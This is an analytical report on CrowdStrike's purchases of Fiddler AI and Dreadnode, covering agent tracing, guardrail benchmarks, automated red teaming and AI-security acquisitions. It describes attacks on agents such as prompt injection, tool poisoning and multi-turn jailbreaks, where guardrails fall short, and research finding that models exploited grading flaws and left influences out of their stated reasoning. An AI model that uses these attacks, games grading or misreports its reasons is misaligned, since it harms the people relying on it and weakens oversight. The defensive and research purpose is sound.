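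In its press release on the round, Fiddler (2026) said its revenue had more than quadrupled in 18 months, but gave no amounts. Karthik Rao, chief executive of the audience-measurement company Nielsen, called the software "fundamental to our AI strategy" in the same release. Fiddler also said it wanted to be the "neutral control plane" for AI systems, meaning a single layer for monitoring and governing them, regardless of who made their parts. It may find it harder to present itself as neutral once it is part of CrowdStrike, at least to companies that buy their security software from a competitor.

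### How Shapley values explain one prediction

One of Fiddler's early methods comes from game theory. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The same calculation can divide a model's prediction among its inputs.

The software starts from a reference case, such as an ordinary invoice. It changes the inputs one at a time to match the invoice being explained and records how much the prediction moves each time. These amounts can depend on the order of the changes, so the software repeats the process for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change it produces across all the orders.

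Suppose the manufacturer has a conventional model that scores invoices for fraud risk from 0 to 100. Its two inputs are whether the bank account is new and whether the amount is unusually large.

| Bank account | Amount | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary | 10 |
| New | Ordinary | 30 |
| Known | Large | 20 |
| New | Large | 80 |

An invoice with a new account and a large amount scores 80, which is 70 points above the reference case. If the account changes first, it adds 20 points (from 10 to 30) and the amount then adds 50. If the amount changes first, it adds 10 points and the account then adds 60. The account's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 60, which is 40, and the amount's Shapley value is the average of 50 and 10, which is 30. The two values add up to the full 70 points, and the accountant learns that the new account mattered somewhat more.

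The answer depends on the reference case. A large invoice from a known account scores 20. The same invoice from a new account scores 60 points higher, and the explanation attributes all 60 to the new account because nothing else differs. In *The Explanation Game* (2019), Fiddler researchers Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly found that small differences in how a method sets up the calculation can produce large differences in the explanation. They recommended treating each explanation as a comparison with a stated set of reference cases.

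The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, as in the table, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to an agent

An agent produces a series of actions, so there is no single score to divide up. An investigator could create one, for instance by measuring how often the invoice agent pays the fraudster across repeated runs of the same task. But the other parts of the calculation also pose problems.

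By the time the agent orders a payment, it may have read 20 pieces of text, including its instructions, several emails and the replies from its tools. Those pieces have 1,048,576 possible combinations. The investigator would have to run each combination several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text, and would need a fake payment system so that no real money moved.

Many of the combinations would also make no sense. In the fraud model, the account and the amount can change separately, but the invoice agent looks up a purchase order only because it has read an invoice. If the investigator removes the email, the agent may never see the purchase order. Fiddler's blog post points out that any step in an agent's loop can return a wrong but plausible answer. An early error can therefore affect every later step. A method that explains only the last step might correctly attribute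 a payment to a number in the agent's notes without showing how the number got there.

### What Fiddler's software does now

According to Deutscher, developers can use the software to try an agent with different models and settings before release and find the least risky combination. The manufacturer might compare two models for its invoice agent on the same test invoices. If the agent still breaks a rule, the developers can go through its steps to find the one that went wrong.

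Once the agent is in use, the software records each run as a trace, a tree of entries with the accountant's request at the top and an entry for each call to a model or a tool. If the invoice agent calls a second agent to check the supplier, the second agent's steps form a branch of the same tree, so an investigator can follow an error from one agent to the other.

Otto reports that Fiddler works with common frameworks that developers use to build their own agents, including LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK. Falcon Guardian's hooks work inside ready-made agents such as Claude Code, and they don't capture the model's replies. Fiddler's traces could cover agents and details that Guardian misses, which gives CrowdStrike a practical reason to want Fiddler.

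The software also raises alerts about drift, for example if the invoice agent normally refers 5% of invoices to the accountant but then refers none for a week.

Another alert covers invented answers by comparing what an agent writes with the text the answer should rest on. This could expose an agent's report of a payment that doesn't appear in the payment system's reply. It would not expose a false account number that a fraudster put in an email, because an answer repeating that number would match its source.

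Finally, companies can keep the traces for audits. Fiddler wants the record to cover what information the agent gathered, which rules applied, who got an exception, and why the system allowed a particular action. For the €12,000 payment, the record could show that the agent had permission to pay suppliers and that the amount needed no further approval. That would explain why the payment went through, which is often what an auditor wants to know, but not why the agent chose that account.

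### The Centor models and the delay they add

Fiddler checks prompts and outputs with its own small language models, called Centor. According to its product page, Fiddler previously called them Trust Models. One looks for jailbreaks and toxic language, another for answers that the source text doesn't support, and a third for sensitive information such as names and medical details. Each model scores the text, and the customer decides which scores lead to a block.

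A small model may do badly on text unlike anything in its training. Fiddler says Centor detects such text and passes it to a larger general-purpose model, which Fiddler also hosts, so the text never leaves the customer's environment. Customers can turn this feature off.

Fiddler advertises more than 80 ready-made checks and presents the lack of calls to outside models as a main advantage. But according to its technical documentation, the checks for answers that draw on retrieved documents do use outside models. A company that can't send its data elsewhere should find out which checks are in this group before turning them on.

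Centor's advertised delay is less than 80 milliseconds per check. If an agent sends 50 requests one after another and Centor screens each once, the task takes at most 50 × 0.08 = 4 seconds longer. If the model needs three seconds to answer each request, the task would take 150 seconds without screening, so Centor would add less than 3 percent. Screening the prompt and the reply separately would double the maximum delay to 8 seconds.

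Other figures from the company are less favourable. In its documentation for Guardrails, the product that blocks text on the basis of Centor's scores, Fiddler promises a delay of less than 100 milliseconds, or up to 5 seconds for the 50 requests. It also warns that the delay grows when the customer's application and Fiddler's software run on separate networks. In the company's own tests in 2025, a check took 105 to 120 milliseconds, or between 5 and 6 seconds for the 50 requests. The accountant would hardly notice these delays. But the 80 milliseconds presumably don't include a second check by the larger model, and a task that needed many of those could take much longer.

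The same documentation lists two limits that matter more than the delay. Guardrails supports only English, so the manufacturer can't count on it to catch an instruction that a fraudster hides in German in a supplier's invoice. Guardrails also doesn't protect streamed replies by default. Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying them word by word as the model writes, so a user may have read a harmful sentence before the check finishes. Fiddler advises customers who need reliable blocking to turn streaming off.

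### How accurate the models are

Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) compares the company's models with products from Amazon and Microsoft and with two checks based on OpenAI's models. Fiddler ran the tests in April 2025 on public datasets and says none of the examples had appeared in its training data. It sampled each dataset at random, with equal numbers of good and bad examples.

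The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are bad with the share of bad texts that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

| What the models looked for | Fiddler | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety | OpenAI-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | None tested |
| Toxic language | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Answers the source doesn't support | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

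Fiddler came first in every category, but its lead over Amazon is small, and Fiddler ran the test itself. It doesn't name the datasets or give their size, so an outsider can't repeat the test or tell whether a gap of 0.02 could be chance. The scoring may also have helped Fiddler. The report gives each product's "best" F1, which usually means the score at whichever cut-off works best on the test data. Fiddler's models return a continuous score, so they allow many cut-offs, while the Amazon and Microsoft products offer only low, medium and high.

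Fiddler's clearest lead was in speed. The slowest competitor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check answers against their sources, needed 8.2 seconds per answer, so 50 checks would take almost seven minutes.

Fiddler's sample has equal numbers of good and bad examples, which makes the results look better than they would in an office, where attacks are rare. Suppose the jailbreak model catches 94 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless texts, which would give an F1 of 0.94 on the balanced sample. If the manufacturer receives 10,000 emails and ten of them contain attacks, the model would catch about nine attacks but also flag about 600 harmless emails, so only about one alert in 65 would be real. The manufacturer could reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but the model would then miss more attacks.

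The test also had no separate category for prompt injection, the attack that most threatens an invoice agent. A hidden note that a supplier has changed banks doesn't look much like a typical jailbreak. The models may have improved since April 2025, but a customer would do better to test them on its own emails than to rely on these scores.

### Whether a record can explain why an agent acted

George Kurtz called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent". According to Alspach, Kurtz promised in the Barcelona keynote that customers would be able to explain what an agent did "and more importantly, why". CrowdStrike goes further on its product page, saying that Falcon Observe will reveal "the reasoning and decisions behind every agent action".

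The comparison with a flight recorder supports only part of this. An aircraft's recorders store instrument readings and cockpit sound, which investigators use to work out the cause of a crash. They can use Fiddler's traces in the same way.

But the traces can have gaps. According to Fiddler's documentation, Guardrails decisions made through two of the gateways it works with, AgentGateway and Portkey, leave no record in Fiddler. If Guardrails blocked a fraudster's email through either one, an investigator would have to look for the evidence elsewhere. "Every agent" is also optimistic, since developers first have to connect an agent to Fiddler's software, and an employee who installs an agent without permission is unlikely to connect it.

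Recording why an agent acted is harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can store that text, such as "The supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account." But a model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its action. Some developers, including OpenAI, have also given customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, in which case the trace can store only that summary.

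*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they concluded that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

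In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of their reasoning.

Both models are now old, and these percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would misreport its reasons for paying an invoice. The questions were also easy enough to answer without much written reasoning. On a long task, a model may have to write down its real plan to carry it out, which probably makes its reasoning more informative, as one OpenAI agent's was during the Hugging Face incident. But the study shows that a model can give a detailed and sensible explanation that leaves out what changed its answer. An investigator who reads that the agent paid a new account because "the purchase order matched"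 can't assume that this was the reason.

Fiddler's own statements about explaining agents differ. Gade said in January that the company understood "not just what agents do, but why they do it", and on the day of the deal he spoke of the need to explain why agents go off course. But Fiddler's January blog post said that tracing "only tells you what happened". It was arguing that customers also need controls, because a trace can't enforce rules. The post did not address whether a model's stated reasons are true. That question matters at least as much, because CrowdStrike will sell the product as a way to explain why agents act as they do.

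A trace can still help answer that question because it preserves the exact text the agent saw. An investigator who finds the fraudster's hidden line in the packaging firm's email could rerun the agent 20 times with a fake payment system and the original email, then another 20 times with the line deleted. If the agent pays the fraudster in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the line almost certainly caused the payment, whatever reasons the agent gave. Calculating a Shapley value also involves changing inputs and comparing the results, but this test checks one suspected cause instead of a million combinations.

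To use this method, the investigator needs the same version of the model, which its developer may have replaced, and copies of the supplier database and purchase orders as they stood on the day. Somebody also has to suspect the right line. If the agent split the €12,000 invoice to avoid a manager's approval, there may be no single line to delete, because the accountant's deadline, the approval limit and the model's training could all have contributed.

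## 3 November 2026: the agreement to buy Dreadnode

On 3 November, CrowdStrike also agreed to buy Dreadnode, another startup, whose software attacks a customer's AI models and agents with known methods and reports which attacks worked. A manufacturer could use it to look for failures in its invoice agent before the agent handles real money. If the agent later paid the wrong account, Fiddler's traces could help the manufacturer find out why.

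### The deal and the company

Alspach reports that The Wall Street Journal put the price of Dreadnode at about $95 million. The Tech Buzz's figures for Fiddler and the two deals together imply a price of about $200 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike has confirmed neither price. According to Otto, the form of payment and the timetable are the same as for Fiddler.

Will Pearce, who had led AI red teams at Microsoft and Nvidia, founded Dreadnode with Nick Landers. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the company's researchers, had worked on Counterfit and PyRIT, two Microsoft toolkits for attacking AI systems. Dreadnode raised $14 million in February 2025. Pearce was once its chief executive, but Brad Palm held the post when CrowdStrike announced the deal. Palm said Dreadnode started from the belief that the best way to find weaknesses in AI systems is to think like an attacker.

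Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the participant tries to get a chatbot to reveal a string of characters, called a flag, that it has been instructed to keep secret. The participant then submits the flag as proof of success. The Black Hat security conference used Crucible for a competition in 2024. Dreadnode has also used the site's large record of how people attack language models in its research.

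### How the software attacks an agent

Automated red teaming starts with a target and a forbidden outcome. For the invoice agent, the target could be a copy of the agent connected to a fake payment system, and the forbidden outcome could be a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier database. A second language model, the attacker, writes a doctored invoice, and the software sends it to the agent. A scorer, often a third language model, rates how fully the attack succeeded on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent referred the invoice to the accountant, the attacker uses that response to write a new version. The loop ends when an attempt succeeds or the software reaches its limit on attempts.

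*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists 46 attack strategies built on this loop. Many differ mainly in how they choose the next attempt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning tries several variations, drops the least promising and develops the rest. Crescendo opens with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns, exploiting a model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far.

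The software can also rewrite an attempt without changing its aim, for example by translating it into a less common language, encoding it, or setting it inside a role-play. These rewrites often work because developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly in ordinary English. Other attacks are specific to agents, such as passing a malicious instruction from one agent to another. A few older methods slightly alter an image so that a conventional model misclassifies it.

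Kurtz said in Barcelona that Dreadnode runs more than 100 attack strategies, over twice the 46 listed in the paper. The company may have added some since May, or CrowdStrike may count them differently. The total means little by itself because strategies can be combined with Dreadnode's more than 450 ways of rewriting an attempt. Even 46 strategies and 450 rewrites give 20,700 combinations, though many would make no sense.

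The software ranks its findings by severity, based on the kind of harm and the score. Misuse of a tool, which would include paying a fraudster, is rated critical at a score of 0.9 or more, high from 0.7, medium from 0.5 and low from 0.3. The ranking doesn't seem to reflect how much money is at stake, so an agent that can pay €50 would get the same rating as one that can pay €12,000. Staff can correct ratings by hand, and may need to do so fairly often. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can overestimate severity, for instance by treating a partly compliant answer as a full success.

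### Malicious tools and compliance labels

Deutscher reports that Dreadnode also looks for weaknesses in the MCP servers an agent uses. A model chooses a tool by reading the server's description of it, so a malicious server can attack the agent through that text. In tool poisoning, the description contains a hidden instruction, such as to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. Schema poisoning puts the instruction in the list of details that the tool asks for. In shadowing, one server's tool imitates or interferes with a tool from another server, so the agent might send a payment through the wrong one. A "rug pull" changes a tool after the company has approved it. A check before approval would miss this, so the manufacturer would have to keep checking for as long as it used the server.

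The software labels each finding with the matching entries in published security frameworks. One of these is a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models, published by OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security. If a hidden line in an email redirects a payment, the finding is labeled as prompt injection, the first item on the list. If the agent could pay any amount without approval, the label is excessive agency, the sixth item.

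Dreadnode's labels also refer to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. This voluntary framework describes how an organisation should handle risk, so these labels refer to activities, such as measuring a system's security, rather than particular flaws. The labels save an auditor some sorting, but they don't show that the manufacturer complies with either framework, because the software assigns them automatically from the type of attack and the type of harm.

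### Whether programs attack better than people

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days. It classified the sessions as manual or automated by features such as the number and timing of requests, with two language models helping to judge unclear cases. It then checked whether each person eventually solved each challenge.

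People who used any automation succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. They used automation in 347 cases, about 5 percent of the total. The success rate was 76.9 percent in the 160 cases where the person relied entirely on automation and 63.1 percent in the 187 where the person also worked by hand.

The participants chose their own methods, which weakens this as evidence for automation. People who can write an attack program may be better at attacking in general, and those who bother to write one are probably more determined. Automated sessions also contained more attempts, 472.5 on average against 8 in manual ones. But a large part of automation's benefit is that it can make more attempts than most people would. In one session, a program failed 613 times to extract a hidden database table from a chatbot and succeeded on the 614th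 attempt, with a request that misspelled the table's name.

When people did succeed, they were faster by hand, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. Some of this difference is also selection, since people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute. One participant got a chatbot to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with ideas and use programs to try variations. This seems sensible, though in their data the mixed cases did worse than the fully automated ones.

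### Models that attack other models

A person still had to write those programs. In *AIRTBench* (2025), Dawson, Mulla and colleagues tested whether language models could write the programs and solve the challenges without human help. They gave 12 models 70 Crucible challenges, with the same description and starter code that human participants receive. Each model could write and run its own programs, and had up to 100 steps to find the flag. Most models attempted every challenge ten times. GPT-4.5 averaged about five attempts per challenge because OpenAI withdrew it during the study.

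| Model | Challenges solved at least once, of 70 | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

An attack counts as successful only if the model submits the right flag, which makes these results more reliable than a language model's opinion of whether the attack worked. The models did best at prompt injection, the main threat to an invoice agent. The six strongest succeeded in 49 percent of their attempts on average. The models did much worse at breaking into the systems around a model, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 26 percent. On the hardest challenges, all 12 models together succeeded in 1.8 percent of attempts.

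Dawson and colleagues also say that models solved hard challenges more than 5,000 times as efficiently as people. This comparison is doubtful. On one hard challenge, the four people who succeeded took 1,296.5 hours on average, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes. The human average is 54 days, too long to be continuous work. The earlier Crucible study measured the time from a person's first attempt to the successful one, including nights and any weeks away, and the benchmark's human times appear to be measured the same way. Claude also failed that challenge in nine of its ten attempts.

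All 12 models are at least 18 months old, so the scores are a poor guide to what an attacker could do today. Newer results suggest that models have become much better at attacking software. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had solved most of the tasks in ExploitGym at least once, and in July its agents broke into Hugging Face. These results involved attacks on ordinary software, so they aren't directly comparable with AIRTBench. But a manufacturer should assume that fraudsters can automate their attacks too, especially since Dreadnode's development kit is open source.

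### The test of Llama 4 Scout

Dreadnode's newest published test used an agent to run the attacks. The user describes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses the methods, writes the code and reports the results. Dheekonda and colleagues used it on Llama 4 Scout, the Meta model that had solved seven challenges in AIRTBench. They set 68 goals, mostly to make the model produce harmful or discriminatory text, and combined three attack strategies with four kinds of rewriting or none. The agent carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 attempts, in about three hours.

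The model complied at least partly in 421 of the 674 attacks, or 62.5 percent. It complied fully in 401 (59.5 percent), partly in 20, and refused the other 253. The headline success rate is higher, at 85 percent, because it appears to count all 573 attacks that produced a finding of any severity. The model must have refused at least 152 of those.

The same language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both the attacks and the judgments. In the paper's subtitle, the researchers claim to cut red teaming from weeks to hours, but they didn't compare the agent with human experts. They expect a full assessment to take days.

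The test also involved a model that answered in text and had no tools to misuse. It shows that the software can quickly find ways past an older model's safety training with little human work, but not whether it would find the weaknesses of an invoice agent that reads emails and makes payments. Dreadnode's catalogue includes attacks for such agents, but this test didn't try them.

### What a passed test leaves open

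Even if the invoice agent resists every method in Dreadnode's catalogue, a fraudster could use one that isn't in it. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that "no fixed catalog can claim complete coverage."

The agent may also be vulnerable to a method it has just resisted, since its responses vary. If a doctored invoice fools the agent once in every 100 tries, a test that sends it ten times has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem (0.99¹⁰). In AIRTBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in roughly a quarter of its attempts even on the 43 challenges it could solve.

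A result also applies only to the agent as it was when it was tested. The developer might replace the model, somebody at the manufacturer might reword the agent's instructions, or the IT department might connect the agent to a new MCP server. Any of these changes could introduce a new weakness. Dreadnode itself had to switch the models behind some Crucible challenges on its site after the old models' developers retired them.

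The company's answer is to test repeatedly. Developers can run Dreadnode's software from the command line, on a schedule or automatically whenever they change the agent. This should catch many weaknesses that a change introduces, as long as the manufacturer knows about the change. Repeated testing also lets Dreadnode add new attacks as researchers discover them, though a fraudster may use one first.

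An attempt on the invoice agent takes about five calls to its model, so a test with as many attempts as the one on Llama 4 Scout would need almost 39,000 calls, plus those made by the attacker and the judge. The manufacturer would therefore probably run a small set of tests after each minor change and the full set less often. The tests should also include ordinary invoices, because an agent that never paid anyone would pass every security test.

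How the manufacturer responds to a finding matters as much as how often it tests. Dreadnode lets customers export successful attacks as training data, which developers can use to teach a model to refuse them. The model may then score better on the test but be little better at resisting attacks that are worded differently. Checking account numbers against the supplier database is a more reliable fix for the invoice agent, because it works however the fraudster words the invoice, as long as the agent can't edit the database.

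### Where CrowdStrike will use Dreadnode

CrowdStrike has sold this kind of testing as a service since November 2024, when it launched AI Red Team Services (CrowdStrike, 2024). In that service, its own specialists look for weaknesses in a customer's AI systems. Buying Dreadnode would give CrowdStrike software that customers can run much more often than they could hire a team.

Deutscher says Guardian will use Dreadnode's findings to recommend improvements. For the invoice agent, the useful recommendation would be the check on account numbers. CrowdStrike hasn't shown how specific its recommendations will be, and recommending that check would require knowing how the manufacturer's payment system works.

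Dreadnode's team will join the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, a research group that CrowdStrike announced on 1 September. The lab brings together AI researchers, specialists in attacking systems, and staff who respond to break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE. Its first product is SafeMind, a set of AI security models based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. One model, Red Tempest, looks for ways to attack a company's systems, and another, Blue Solano, tries to close them off. CrowdStrike's software runs the two against each other repeatedly so that both improve.

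CrowdStrike (2026) claimed that SafeMind detects 29 percent more than leading models, fixes problems six times as fast and costs 99 percent less. SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders cannot assess these figures because the company named neither the models it compared nor its method.

The day after the Dreadnode announcement, CrowdStrike introduced Agentic Adversary Emulation, a service that uses Red Tempest. It tests how an attacker could combine several weaknesses to reach a company's most important systems, proposes fixes, and attacks again to see whether they work. Alspach reports that it is in early access through selected partners. Red Tempest attacks a company's systems in general, so it could be useful alongside Dreadnode's software, which attacks the company's AI. A fraudster who hijacked the invoice agent, for example, might use its access to get further into the network.

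Kurtz said that what Dreadnode's software learns will make SafeMind stronger. This is plausible, because records of successful attacks are good training material for a model meant to find or stop them. CrowdStrike would presumably get some of those records from Crucible and its own research, but customers' tests would produce them too. A fraudster could use a list of messages that make the invoice agent pay a stranger, so before running a test the manufacturer should ask where CrowdStrike stores the results and whether it trains its models on them.

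## 2024 to 2026: security companies buy AI-security startups

CrowdStrike's agreements to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode follow two years of similar deals. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map*, an online directory, lists four purchases of AI-security companies in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Those 37 companies are 8 percent of the 466 in the directory. Prompt Security sells AI-security software itself, and SentinelOne, a CrowdStrike rival, bought it in 2025.

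### The main purchases

Most of the prices for 2024 and 2025 come from *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an article by the research firm Forrester, and some are rough. Forrester puts Protect AI at $650 million, while Software Strategies Blog (2026) estimates about $500 million. Forrester estimates about $500 million for Robust Intelligence, while the website Security Careers Help gives about $400 million. The table uses Forrester's figures where they exist and includes only deals with a known price or valuation.

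| Announced | Buyer | Startup | What the startup does | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Tests AI models and protects them from attacks | About $500 million | Analysts' estimate |
| 28 April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Scans and attacks models to find weaknesses, and protects them in use | $650 million | Analysts' figure |
| 29 May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Finds risks in a company's use of AI | About $105 million | Analysts' figure |
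| 5 August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitors the use of generative AI | About $250 million | Analysts' figure |
| 3 September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Governs a company's use of AI | $300–350 million | Analysts' figure |
| 11 September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Filters what goes into and comes out of models | $180 million | Analysts' figure |
| 16 September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Filters text for models and agents | About $300 million | Analysts' figure |
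| 16 September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Filters prompts and replies | $260 million | Press report |
| January 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | Controls what accounts can access | $740 million | Analysts' figure |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Tests models and agents with simulated attacks | Undisclosed; last valued at $86 million | Press report of the valuation |
| May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | Controls the use of AI in the browser | About $205 million | Official |
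| 28 July 2026 | Cyera | Oasis Security | Manages the identities of agents and other software | $1 billion | Press report |
| 3 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Tests agents and records what they do | About $400 million | Press report |
| 3 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Attacks AI systems to find weaknesses | About $95 million | Press report |
| 3 December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Maps, monitors and blocks agents | About $700 million | Official |

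NAND Research's *Research Note* gives the price of SGNL, and *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) gives the price of Oasis. Palmer's May roundup gives the terms of Akamai's agreement with LayerX.

In August 2026, Fortinet, which sells firewalls, announced that it would buy Virtue AI. Kerravala (2026) says in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that the startup tests AI systems automatically and protects them while they run. Palo Alto Networks also bought two companies that year, the AI-security specialist Koi and Portkey, which makes an AI gateway, according to Coker (2026) in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*.

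### Which functions the large vendors now own

Most of these startups do one or more of four jobs: they test models and agents before release, filter prompts and replies, monitor agents at work, or manage the identities and permissions that agents use. Dreadnode tests models and agents. Fiddler mainly monitors agents, but it also tests them before release and filters text with its Centor models. CrowdStrike already has Pangea's filter and SGNL's access controls, so it would own a product for each job once the two deals close.

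The next table shows how six large vendors cover the four jobs. A dash means none of the vendor's purchases or products described here does that job, though the vendor may sell another product that does.

| Vendor | Testing before release | Filtering of prompts | Monitoring of agents | Identity for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode and Fiddler (both pending) | Pangea; Fiddler (pending) | Falcon Guardian (its own product); Fiddler (pending) | SGNL |
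| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Protect AI | Chronosphere | CyberArk |
| F5 | — | CalypsoAI | Zenity (pending) | Zenity, for permissions (pending) |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Robust Intelligence | Project Quarry (its own tool) | — |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Prompt Security | Prompt Security | — |
| Check Point | Lakera | Lakera | — | — |

Palo Alto Networks is the only other vendor in the table with an entry in every column. According to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025), Protect AI brought it red teaming and protection for models in use. Palo Alto covers the other two jobs with much larger purchases, which Software Strategies Blog puts at about $25 billion for CyberArk, an identity company, and $3.35 billion for Chronosphere, an observability company. Both companies do far more than secure AI, so these prices are a poor guide to what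 Fiddler or SGNL should cost.

F5's purchase of Zenity is the closest recent parallel to CrowdStrike's plans. Zenity's software lists a company's agents, along with the tools and data each can reach, and flags permissions that are too broad (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). For example, it could flag a manufacturer's invoice agent that can change the supplier database but only needs to read it. Removing the agent's permission to make changes would stop a fraudster from using it to replace a supplier's account number.

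An administrator can also describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and Zenity's software turns the description into a rule. If an agent breaks the rule, the software blocks the action or shuts the agent down, depending on how serious the violation is. This feature is narrower than the November version of CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch.

### How $495 million compares with other prices

The median of Forrester's eight prices is about $280 million. If The Wall Street Journal's figures are right, Fiddler cost more than six of the eight startups, and Dreadnode cost less than any of them. The Tech Buzz's figures, roughly $300 million for Fiddler and an implied $200 million for Dreadnode, would put Fiddler close to the median and Dreadnode just above CalypsoAI.

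CrowdStrike is paying nearly twice as much for Fiddler AI and Dreadnode combined as it reportedly paid for Pangea, but a third less than for SGNL. The four purchases total about $1.5 billion in under 14 months. On 23 November, CrowdStrike agreed to pay far more, $43.9 billion in shares, for the network security company Zscaler. *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market* (Eddy and Walker, 2026) calls the Zscaler deal the largest cybersecurity acquisition on record, ahead of Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz.

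Another way to judge a price is to compare it with the money a startup has raised. Dreadnode's reported price is almost seven times the $14 million it raised in 2025, compared with four times for Fiddler. Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million, and investors valued it at $86 million in July 2025, a little under four times as much, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI may have paid more than that valuation. The comparison also makes a startup that needed little money look expensive, even at a modest price.

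Revenue would be a better measure, but neither Fiddler nor Dreadnode has published its revenue. For comparison, F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. F5 plans to complete the deal between January and March, so the $20 million probably covers six to nine months, which would be $27 million to $40 million over a full year. F5 would then be paying roughly 18 to 26 times annual revenue. At the same multiple, a price of $400 million would imply that Fiddler takes in $15 million to $23 million a year. Fiddler's real revenue could be well outside this range, because CrowdStrike may value the company for its engineers or for what it adds to Falcon Guardian.

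Buyers also have many companies to choose from, and CrowdStrike had alternatives to Fiddler. Prompt Security's directory lists 304 vendors under observability and governance, its largest category and the one that best fits Fiddler. Many of them also do other things, and probably few have Fiddler's eight years of experience.

### Why large vendors are buying

Security companies may be buying AI-security startups because customers want fewer suppliers. The research firm Sacra argues in *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* that central security teams are replacing developers as the ones who choose AI-security tools, and that these teams prefer fewer vendors, a single invoice and quicker approval. A manufacturer that already uses CrowdStrike could add Falcon Observe to its contract, but its purchasing department would have to vet a new startup before buying from it.

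Vendors are acting on this belief. CrowdStrike plans to sell its own products and Zscaler's under one contract, which would help it reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). The investment bank Momentum Cyber counted a record 449 cybersecurity deals in its report on the third quarter of 2026. The South Korean newspaper article *글로벌 보안 M&A 449건 '역대 최다'…협력 뒤처진 韓, 통합플랫폼 강화 서둘러야* (박, 2026) attributes the record to competition between integrated platforms. But this only shows what sellers expect customers to want. Stronger evidence would be how many customers drop a specialist's product when their main supplier offers a similar one.

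Large vendors also buy startups because developing the technology themselves takes time. Forrester says they saw that their older products didn't recognize prompt injection or data leaks through AI, and bought the missing technology. They were also competing for specialists and didn't want to be the only major vendor without an AI-security product. The blogger kenhuangus, in *Agentic AI Security*, similarly describes deals of $50 million to $100 million as purchases of research talent. Dreadnode's reported price falls in that range, and its team will join CrowdStrike's research lab.

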